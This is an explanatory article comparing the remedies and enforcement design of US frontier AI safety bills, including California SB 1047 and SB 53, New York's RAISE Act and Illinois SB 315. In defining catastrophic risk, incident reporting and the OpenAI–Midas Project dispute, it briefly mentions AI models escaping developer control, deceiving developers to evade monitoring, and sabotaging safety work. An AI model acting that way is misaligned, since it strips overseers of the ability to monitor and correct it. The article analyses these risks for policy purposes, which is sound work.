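# Penalties and injunctions for pre-deployment safety duties in US frontier AI bills

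## The frontier AI bills and the remedies they use

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model near the limit of what the technology can do at the time. US lawmakers have mostly defined these models by the amount of computation used to train them, usually with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Since 2024, legislators in California, New York, Illinois and Congress have written bills that impose safety duties on the companies building them. Some are pre-deployment duties, which cover what a developer must or must not do before making a model available to others. Each duty has a remedy, which is what a court or agency can do to a developer who breaks it.

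Latham & Watkins' client alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three state laws now on the books, which share a definition of "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in one incident. The harm must also come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Harms such as biased hiring software and invented legal citations fall well outside this definition.

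### The state measures and where they stand

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first of these state bills, California's SB 1047, in February 2024. The Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August and the Senate 30–9 the next day, according to the tracker entry in Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. It had the widest set of remedies of any of these state measures, and others borrowed from it, including the first New York bill, which repeats whole clauses nearly word for word.

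Wiener introduced SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in January 2025. That September, the Assembly approved it 59–7 and the Senate 29–8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. As of December 2026, it is the only one of these laws that developers must obey.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has two versions. The legislature passed the first in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to a chapter amendment, which in New York is a follow-up law that makes the changes the governor negotiated as a condition of signing. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the amendment's introduction on 6 January 2026, final passage on 11 March and signature on 27 March. The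 amendment repeals the 2025 article and substitutes a new one, which is much closer to SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Summaries of RAISE from 2025 therefore describe provisions that have mostly been removed.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first US law to require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers. The state Senate passed it on 21 May 2026 and the General Assembly completed its passage on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Latham & Watkins give 7 July). It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty and the duty to have a safety framework (the developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk) start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois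 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). So during 2027 the Illinois attorney general will be able to sue over an unreported safety incident, but not over a missing framework.

The federal bills and drafts of 2025 and 2026, some of which would let an agency block a model's release, have not become law. Instead, a June 2026 executive order by President Trump set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

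The list of states has not grown since the summer. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published in late October, covers the same three states. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) treated SB 53 as the model that New York and Illinois had followed.

### Who each law reaches

The thresholds have changed more than the shared 10²⁶ figure suggests. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had two tests for a new model, and both had to be met: more than 10²⁶ operations, and a compute cost above $100 million. Compute cost means the price of the computing power used in training, reckoned at average market rates for cloud computing. A company that adapted an existing covered model came under the bill if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million doing it. The cost test had a built-in drift. As computing gets cheaper, a training run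 of the same size costs less, and at some point it drops below the line. (The bill also adjusted the dollar figures upward for inflation, which pushes the same way.)

The June 2025 version of RAISE used a similar pair of tests. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists them as more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute cost. It also lists a separate $5 million threshold for models made by "knowledge distillation", which means using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

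The enacted laws replace training cost with company revenue as a threshold. Under SB 53, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". One that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has considerably more duties. New York's rewritten act and the Illinois act use the same two figures. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited New York colleges doing academic research.

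The revenue threshold also determines who can be fined. In all three enacted laws, the clause that lets the attorney general collect a penalty for safety violations applies only to large frontier developers. SB 1047 would have applied in full to a company that spent $150 million on computing to train one model past 10²⁶ operations and earned $200 million last year. So would RAISE as its sponsor introduced it in March 2025, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a large developer by more than $100 million of total training spending. Under the enacted laws, this company must still publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents, but the main penalty clause does not apply to it if it does neither. That looks like a real gap, though perhaps a small one while most companies at the frontier are very rich.

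### What the veto said about enforcement

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's thresholds. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them.

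Newsom did not object to fines, damages or court orders in his veto message. He agreed with Senator Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable." Wiener replied in a statement from his office that the big laboratories' safety commitments were admirable but "not enforceable", and that the veto left those companies with no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

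SB 53 kept the compute threshold that Newsom had criticized in his veto message, with company revenue replacing training cost. It dropped the attorney general's power to seek a court order, which he had not criticized. This is a bit odd if one takes the message at face value. The message doesn't explain why the power was dropped, though there may well have been reasons in the negotiations.

Hochul's stated reason for reworking RAISE doesn't explain why the remedies changed either. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", which is a complaint about the duties rather than the remedies. Yet the rewrite also removed the court orders and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the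 RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their previous level.

### The remedies in ordinary words

A civil penalty is money paid to the state for breaking a law. A judge can order it in a civil case without a criminal conviction. Under these laws, the state attorney general brings that case. Damages compensate for a loss, so someone must have suffered one. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general recover damages, plus punitive damages, an extra amount that punishes especially bad conduct.

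An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A company that disobeys one is in contempt of court and risks further sanctions for the contempt alone. The types differ mostly in timing. A temporary restraining order is for emergencies and lasts days. A preliminary injunction preserves the status quo until trial, and a permanent injunction is part of the final judgment.

Under SB 53, an employee responsible for catastrophic-safety work who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can ask a court for temporary or preliminary relief, and a permanent injunction may follow. The test, reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, is fairly easy to pass, and the order stays in force while the company appeals. The drafters therefore knew how to write a strong injunction clause, but they gave the attorney general only a civil penalty for breaches of the safety duties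 themselves.

Declaratory relief is a ruling that states what the law requires without ordering anyone to act. For example, a court could decide whether a new model falls below the compute threshold if the developer and the attorney general disagree. If the court ruled against the developer, the developer could continue as before without being in contempt, but that issue would already be decided against it in the next lawsuit.

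A criminal penalty is a fine or prison term imposed after a conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. According to the bill summary on LegiPlex, an earlier draft of SB 1047 would have expanded the crime of perjury, which is willfully making a false statement under oath or penalty of perjury. Amendments in August 2024 replaced that provision with civil penalties. None of the state measures, in their final form, makes a false safety statement a crime.

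The last remedy is the agency order, in which a government agency forbids or suspends a release on its own authority and the developer has to go to court to get the order lifted. Both the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its rewritten form, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbid a large frontier developer to deploy a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement is closer to business registration than to drug approval, because the items listed for the statement are names, addresses, owners and contact people, and neither act provides for the agency to refuse a filing because the model looks dangerous. The agency's sanction for deploying without a statement is a fine of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing.

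### Before release and after it

An injunction against release, or an agency's blocking order, can keep an unsafe AI model from being released, much as a judge can stop an owner from opening an apartment building with cracked supports. Civil penalties, damages and criminal penalties come after the harm, like fining the owner once the building has collapsed.

The prospect of a heavy fine may lead a developer to fix safety problems before they cause harm. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to follow its own framework even if nobody has been hurt, and in principle could do so before the model is released. But the attorney general could win only money, and the developer could release the model while the case went on.

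An injunction issued after a model's release may still do some good if the model runs on the company's servers, because the court can order the company to switch it off. But if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, the injunction cannot recall the copies.

The table covers only the remedies each measure provides for breaches of its safety duties, so it leaves out SB 53's whistleblower injunction. The June 2025 RAISE row follows a summary by the law firm Willkie (2025), which lists civil penalties and injunctive or declaratory relief. Where the table has a "no", an attorney general might still get that remedy under another statute, since all three enacted laws expressly preserve remedies under other laws.

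| Measure | Civil penalty | Damages | Injunction | Declaratory relief | Criminal penalty | Agency blocking order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, as passed (vetoed) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as rewritten in 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
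| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

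## Choosing what counts as a violation

A court can order any remedy in the table above only if the attorney general shows that the developer broke a duty. If the law doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model, the state has no case against a company that releases one, even if the law sets fines at a billion dollars.

Drafters have used two main kinds of duty. A release ban forbids a developer to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of the severe harms the bill defines. A publish-and-comply duty requires the developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act had both a release ban and a required safety plan. The current laws in California, New York and Illinois have no release ban.

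### The release bans

In the version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed, section 22603(b) required a developer to assess, before release, whether a model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace a model's actions, and any resulting harm, back to the model. Section 22603(c) then forbade release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable such a harm. A developer could therefore complete every step in (b) and still violate (c) by releasing a model that posed that risk.

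Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered other harms of comparable gravity, and harm on that scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

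AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) contains the version of RAISE that the New York legislature passed. Under section 1421(1), before deploying a model, a large developer had to have a written safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, send that copy to two state offices and keep test records that outsiders could replicate. It also had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". Section 1421(2) banned deployment that would create such a risk. The definition of a safety protocol required it to describe reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm if the developer carried them out, so a plan too weak to do that did not qualify.

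New York defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage. It also limited the developer's responsibility for what other people did with a model. If a terrorist used one to make a pathogen, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. Since many of the feared scenarios involve people misusing a model, this would have narrowed the ban considerably.

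Both bans also applied to some internal uses of a model, not just its release. SB 1047 covered any use beyond training the model, evaluating it or complying with the law, and RAISE defined "deploy" in much the same way. A company that used a dangerous model only in-house, to work on its own software, could have broken either ban. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so the duties that start at deployment don't apply to internal use, though the safety framework still has to cover it.

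### Reasonable assurance and reasonable care

Before August 2024, drafts of SB 1047 asked developers for "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Auditors use the phrase for a high, though not absolute, level of confidence. Amendments that month replaced it with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, which a developer meets by doing what a sensible developer would have done in the same position. The change moved the test from the result to the developer's conduct. A developer that tested well, fixed what it found and then ran into a danger nobody had foreseen would probably have met the care standard, but under the older wording the attorney general could have argued that its assurance had turned out to be wrong.

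Section 22606(b) of the final bill gave judges four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, all of them "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it
- whether the protocol and its implementation were inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models
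- the quality and rigor of the developer's work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risk

The comparison with competitors could help either side. If every leading company skips a certain test, skipping it looks normal. But the comparison was not conclusive, so a judge could still have found the whole industry careless.

The change to reasonable care softened the safeguards duty more clearly than it softened the ban. The ban, in section 22603(c), doesn't mention care, so on a literal reading a careful developer would still have violated it by releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A defendant would no doubt have argued that any risk remaining after reasonable care is reasonable, and a judge might well have agreed. RAISE had no list of factors for deciding what was "appropriate" or "unreasonable", so it left both terms to the courts.

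### Publish-and-comply duties

SB 53 instead requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, under section 22757.12 in the text that AGORA archives. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to spot dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased model weights, and how it reviews its assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model. SB 53 does not set the thresholds or require a developer to stop a release if a model crosses one.

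SB 53 also requires the developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model. A large developer's report must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Because the report can come out at the same time as the model, the attorney general may not learn that a model did badly in its tests until the day it is released. SB 53 requires only summaries, whereas SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act required test records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the tests.

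Section 22757.15 lists what a large developer can pay a civil penalty for:

- failing to publish or transmit a required document that complies with the law
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its framework (a good-faith statement that was reasonable in the circumstances is exempt)
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to comply with its own framework

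SB 53 does not list releasing a dangerous model as a violation. If a developer's framework is weak but covers all ten subjects, and the developer follows it and reports honestly, it can release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous without violating the act. The legislature seems to have noticed the problem. One of the act's opening findings is that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. But findings only explain why a legislature acted, and no operative clause makes due care a duty.

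New York's amended act, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of this, including the finding about due care and the same four kinds of violation. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while a California framework describes how the developer "approaches" it. This small difference may matter in court, because a vague framework is more likely to count as a non-compliant document in New York. The state's new AI office can also make rules and may consider further reporting and publication requirements, but it probably can't use that power to bring back a release ban.

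The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the final text of SB 315, again has nearly the same duties and list of violations, but it adds failing to get the yearly independent audit as a violation. The auditor sees unredacted material, can have no financial interest in the developer, and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. That section includes the duty to follow the framework, so an audit should make it harder to hide a breach. But the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is any good, and a bad audit report doesn't stop a release.

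Illinois also has a gap in its first year. The transparency-report clause has no delayed date, so it presumably applies from 1 January 2027. The risk summaries in that report cover assessments made under the developer's framework, but Illinois won't require a framework until 1 January 2028. In the meantime, a developer with a framework written for California will have something to summarize, while one without a framework could argue that it has nothing to report.

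### How New York dropped its ban

The legislature passed RAISE on 12 June 2025, but Governor Hochul did not receive it until December (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). A New York governor can respond to a bill with a "redline", a set of proposed edits to negotiate with lawmakers. People who had seen Hochul's redline told The American Prospect that she had replaced the entire bill with text much like California's SB 53. On 11 December, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), citing a person familiar with the talks, reported that her changes removed both the release ban and the requirement for safety standards that reasonably reduce the risk of harm. AI companies had been urging her to bring the bill closer to SB 53, and WRVO (2025) reported that their lobbyists were lobbying her directly.

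Lawmakers did not accept this at first. City & State New York (2025) describes an apparent stalemate, with Hochul treating her proposal as her best offer. She had reportedly threatened to replace the whole text or veto the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise dropped the release ban and took California's law as its base, adding a few stronger provisions, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California allows 15 days in most cases.

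The duty to put appropriate safeguards in place attracted less attention. Three days after Hochul signed the bill, DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) named the ban and the safeguards duty as the bill's two substantive obligations. The firm expected the ban to be dropped but was unsure about the safeguards duty, which it thought would be a notable step beyond California if it survived. The 2026 amendment contains neither obligation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary of the changes, has a heading for the loss of the ban but doesn't mention the safeguards duty. Losing that duty may matter nearly as much for enforcement as losing the ban, because an attorney general might have found it easier to point to a missing safeguard than to prove that a whole release was unreasonably risky.

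The rewrite also narrowed the duty to report incidents. The June 2025 text required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended act, a theft of weights generally counts only if someone dies or is injured. The San Francisco Public Press describes the same change in California as turning an early warning system into "post-disaster documentation". That description is mostly right, but both laws still require a report, even if no one is injured, when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

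On paper, New York seems to have had a release ban in force for about a week in March 2026. The June 2025 text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law. Hochul signed it on 19 December, so it was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, eight days before she signed the amendment.

### Arguments over the two kinds of duty

Critics of a release ban usually object that it is vague. There is no agreed way to measure the chance that a new model will help someone kill a hundred people, and no agreed point at which that chance becomes unreasonable. An attorney general and a developer could look at the same test results and disagree in good faith. The attorney general would then choose which releases to challenge, and a judge would settle the acceptable level of risk after the developer had decided to release. Hochul raised this objection when she complained that the bill lacked specificity.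 In the approval message that Berman and Oberfield quote, she presented published frameworks "with standardized criteria" as part of the remedy.

AEI makes a different case for transparency duties, arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a good argument against writing particular tests or safeguards into a statute, but it is weaker against a ban on unreasonable risk, which prescribes neither and can tighten or loosen as knowledge improves. That flexibility also makes the ban vague, so critics can't argue strongly both that it is too vague and that it is too rigid.

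Courts already apply standards like this in negligence cases, but there they can draw on many earlier cases and ordinary accidents. The first judge to hear a frontier model case would have almost nothing to compare it with. The vagueness objection therefore seems fairly strong against the first RAISE Act, which gave judges no factors to weigh, and weaker against SB 1047, which gave them four factors for judging care.

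A publish-and-comply duty is much easier to apply. The attorney general checks whether the company followed its framework and does not have to prove how dangerous the model is. The duty also builds on existing practice. According to the findings in SB 53, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently.

Letting the developer set the standard creates problems. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* pointed out that Hochul's text required companies to publish their test results but did not stop them from releasing a model that had failed the tests. Developers also have a perverse incentive to be vague, because the attorney general can enforce a firm promise but can enforce very little in a vague statement of approach. The most cautious company therefore takes on the most legal risk. Public scrutiny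 pushes the other way, because customers, journalists and employees can see that one company's framework is weaker than another's. It is unclear how strong that pressure is when companies are racing to release models.

### One release by two developers

Suppose two large developers, A and B, each release a model to the public on 1 February 2027 after their own tests put it above risk level X. A's published framework contains the line "no release above risk level X". B's framework explains how the company measures risk and who reviews the results before a release, but sets no risk limit. Both companies publish honest transparency reports that day.

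| Law | Developer A (framework forbids release above X) | Developer B (framework sets no limit) |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Violation on 1 February 2027 | No violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as rewritten | Violation on 1 February 2027 | No violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | No violation, but the same release on or after 1 January 2028 would be one | No violation, in 2027 or 2028 |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Would have been a violation for breaking its own protocol, and also under the ban if the risk was unreasonable | Would have been a violation if the risk was unreasonable |
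| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 text (repealed) | Would have been a violation if the risk was unreasonable, and perhaps also for not implementing its protocol | Would have been a violation if the risk was unreasonable |

The two models are equally dangerous, but under the laws in force on that day, only the company that had promised not to release such a model is in violation. B would also be in violation if its framework left out thresholds altogether, because the framework would then probably not comply with the law. That violation would exist regardless of the release and would date from the day the framework duty first applied to B, which could be as early as 1 January 2026 in California and 1 January 2027 in New York.

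Most of the other violations begin at release, since a developer cannot break a duty to do something "before deploying" until it deploys. (Whether the state can sue before anyone has been hurt is a separate question.) SB 1047 was an exception because it required a safety protocol before training started. B's protocol would have had to specify protections good enough to satisfy the duty of reasonable care, so the attorney general might have had a case against B months before the model existed.

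A might also avoid a violation by changing its framework, which all three laws allow if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A could delete the line about level X on 31 January, release the model the next day and publish the change as late as 2 March. The statutes don't settle whether "its own" framework means the version in force inside the company or the one still on its website, so it is unclear whether A would have failed to comply. The attorney general could at least argue that the old page had become a misleading statement about A's compliance. If A published the new framework before the release, the attorney general would lose even that argument, and A would be in the same position as B.

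## Choosing who may sue and whether harm must come first

A judge would rule on Developer A's release only if someone sued. Every state measure gives the power to sue to the attorney general, the state's elected chief lawyer. Drafters also had to decide whether the attorney general could sue over a breach that had not yet hurt anyone. This question of pre-harm enforcement became one of the main disputes over SB 1047.

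### Why the safety duties belong to the attorney general

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The first RAISE Act stated that it created no private right of action, meaning a right for ordinary people and companies to sue over a breach. The main exception is for employees, and it covers retaliation rather than model safety. A whistleblower whose employer breaks SB 53's rules against retaliation can sue and recover legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

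The statutes don't explain the choice, but there are some likely reasons. A company that releases a model without publishing its risk summary has broken a duty to the public, but usually no particular person has lost anything. If anyone could sue, a competitor could go to court in the week of a rival's launch, and a lawyer could file a weak case in the hope of a settlement. Private plaintiffs could also demand the company's security plans as evidence, which would be a security risk if those plans describe how the company protects its model weights.

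If the attorney general lacks the staff, evidence or will to take on one of the state's biggest companies, nobody else can enforce the safety duties. People injured by a model can still sue for negligence, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out that negligence law already required AI developers to take reasonable care. So the lack of a private right to enforce the duties matters mostly before any harm occurs, when nobody has a negligence claim.

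### How the attorney general would build a case

The attorney general has to find out about a breach before acting on it. Published documents are the easiest source, because anyone can compare a company's framework with what it did and complain if the two don't match. This works only for breaches visible from outside. If a company skipped a test and published a vague summary, a reader would see nothing wrong.

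Developers must also report serious incidents, but the reports don't necessarily go to the office that can sue. In California, developers send them to the Office of Emergency Services. Large developers also send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The office may pass incident reports to other state agencies, but SB 53 doesn't require it to send them to the attorney general. In New York, from 2027, reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, while the attorney general will still bring the cases over safety duties. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act avoided this split by having developers report incidents directly to the attorney general.

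An attorney general who suspects a breach next needs the company's internal documents. SB 1047 required the developer to provide unredacted copies of its safety protocol and audit report on request, and the protocol had to exist before training began. The first RAISE Act gave the attorney general similar access to the protocol but did not require an audit. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must keep the redacted information for five years, but the act does not entitle the attorney general to see it on request.

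| Measure | Safety framework | Audit report | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Unredacted, on request | Unredacted, on request | To the attorney general within 72 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 text (repealed) | On request, with only the redactions that federal law requires | No audit | To the attorney general and the state homeland security division within 72 hours |
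| California SB 53 | Published version, possibly redacted | No audit | To the Office of Emergency Services, in most cases within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, as rewritten | Published version, possibly redacted | No audit | To the new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours |

California's attorney general can still use an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for documents that state departments can issue before any lawsuit. Under SB 1047, refusing to hand over the protocol would itself have been a violation, whereas a company can contest a subpoena by arguing that it is too broad or that the material is privileged, and the attorney general may have to ask a judge to enforce it. That process can easily take longer than the time between a model's final tests and its release. From 2028, Illinois's attorney general will at least have written findings from a yearly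 outside audit to pursue.

Access to documents helps the attorney general only if they know when to ask. None of the state measures required developers to give notice that they were about to release a particular model. The first RAISE Act came closest because it required developers to submit their protocol before deployment, but the same protocol could cover several models.

The attorney general begins the suit by filing a complaint that sets out the alleged violations. Both sides can then demand documents and question witnesses under oath. At trial, the state must show that its version is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal case. To prove that a developer ignored its own framework, the attorney general must show that the company is a large frontier developer, what the framework required, and that the company didn't follow it. The two sides will usually disagree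 about what the framework required.

### Employees as a source of evidence

Employees may know about a skipped test months before anyone else. SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees can make the second kind of report without a violation, so it could reach the attorney general while a model is still in testing. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns.

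The weak point of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrow eligibility to late amendments. An engineer on a product team who sees a colleague delete a bad test result would probably not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but probably not for reporting a danger that broke no law. The second case could well be the more important one, because SB 53 doesn't forbid a dangerous release.

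SB 1047 was broader. It also protected contractors' workers and let the attorney general and the labor commissioner publish redacted whistleblower reports, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

### Anthropic's case for waiting

Anthropic (2024), which SB 1047 would have regulated, made the most developed argument against pre-harm enforcement. In a letter of 23 July 2024 to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the company offered to support the bill if the legislature made a long list of changes. It agreed that catastrophic risks were serious and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage them, but it objected to letting the state sue for large penalties over the quality of a safety protocol when nothing had gone wrong.

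Anthropic's main reason was that nobody yet knew what a good protocol looked like. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting the industry's first safety policy, which was less than a year old. Applying it to a first product launch had still "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic reasoned that if the people who wrote the policy were still finding out what it meant, a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models would probably get some things wrong. Companies would then spend money on measures that didn't make anyone safer, or would have to continue poor practices because the law required them.

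The letter proposed what it called a deterrence model. Each company would have to write and publish a protocol, but the state would not judge its contents. If a catastrophe then occurred, and the protocol had fallen short of best practice in a way that materially contributed, the company would share liability even if a terrorist or other customer had initiated the catastrophe. Anthropic contrasted this with the position of a laptop manufacturer, which a court wouldn't blame for an attack planned on a laptop because it couldn't have prevented the attack. An AI developer can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic thought it should have a duty to investigate such misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

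Some early enforcement would have survived. Anthropic would have let the state act before harm in three situations:

- a company failed to develop, publish or implement a protocol
- a company made materially false statements about its protocol
- there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety

This position is more moderate than enforcing the law only after a disaster, and it is easier for courts to apply. A judge can decide whether a company published a document, or lied about it, without deciding how to test a model for bioweapons knowledge.

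### The reply that liability comes too late

Supporters of early enforcement can agree that best practice is unsettled but still object that the deterrence model penalizes developers only after the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. A judgment against the developer can't undo deaths, and it may not even cover the property damage if that exceeds the company's assets.

That limit also weakens deterrence in advance. Suppose a company worth $50 billion thinks a release has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm to the public is $10 billion. But the most the company can lose is $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. A safeguard that removed the whole risk for $1 billion would be a bargain for the public and a bad investment for the shareholders. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it gets worse as the possible harm grows,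 which is awkward for a law about catastrophes. (Executives presumably also care about not killing people, so the sum overstates the problem somewhat.)

The state would also have to prove that a defect in the protocol materially contributed to the disaster, which would be hard after, say, a cyberattack in which the attackers used several companies' models. A skipped safety test is much easier to prove while the company still has the records and the employees involved.

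Brookings agreed, writing two days before the veto that the change made at Anthropic's request "significantly decreases the protective power" of SB 1047, though it did not argue the point in detail.

Neither side really answers the other's argument. Regulators who sue before they know which precautions work may enforce the wrong ones, but if they wait until they know, they may find out from an accident. The case for early enforcement seems strongest where a company has skipped a precaution it had itself judged necessary, because then the state doesn't have to supply the expertise.

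### What the August 2024 amendment did

The amendments that Senator Wiener announced on 15 August 2024 partly addressed Anthropic's objections. They dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new agency that Anthropic had opposed, and moved its main tasks to an existing agency. They also limited the large fines, which were scaled to compute cost, to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

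The final text made the fine conditional on actual or imminent harm, but the attorney general could still have asked for an injunction before anyone was hurt, a power Anthropic objected to later that month. The harm also didn't have to be "critical" in the bill's sense of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The text covered any violation that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft of property, with no minimum amount, so one modest theft could have been enough. Brookings therefore overstated the limit when it described the attorney general as able to sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened.

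Anthropic would have let the state penalize a company for failing to publish a protocol, or for lying about it, even if no harm followed. The amended bill restricted penalties more than Anthropic had asked, allowing the large fine for either breach only if there was harm or imminent risk.

SB 53 reversed this a year later, since its penalty has no harm condition. Its list of violations closely resembles the first two items on Anthropic's list, and its usual 15-day deadline for reporting an incident is the one Anthropic proposed in place of SB 1047's 72 hours. The act therefore lets California enforce honesty before any harm occurs, but it adds no new liability for the damage if a model causes a catastrophe, which was the other half of Anthropic's proposal.

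### SB 53's first year

The first public allegation came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating triggered special safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI read its framework as requiring those safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability.

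OpenAI also conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, only proxies. This shows how hard a violation can be to prove. The attorney general would have had to win an argument about the meaning of a document that OpenAI wrote, and then perhaps a technical one about a property that OpenAI itself couldn't measure directly. The case supports what Anthropic wrote about ambiguities in 2024 and shows how an ambiguity can help the company that drafted it. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

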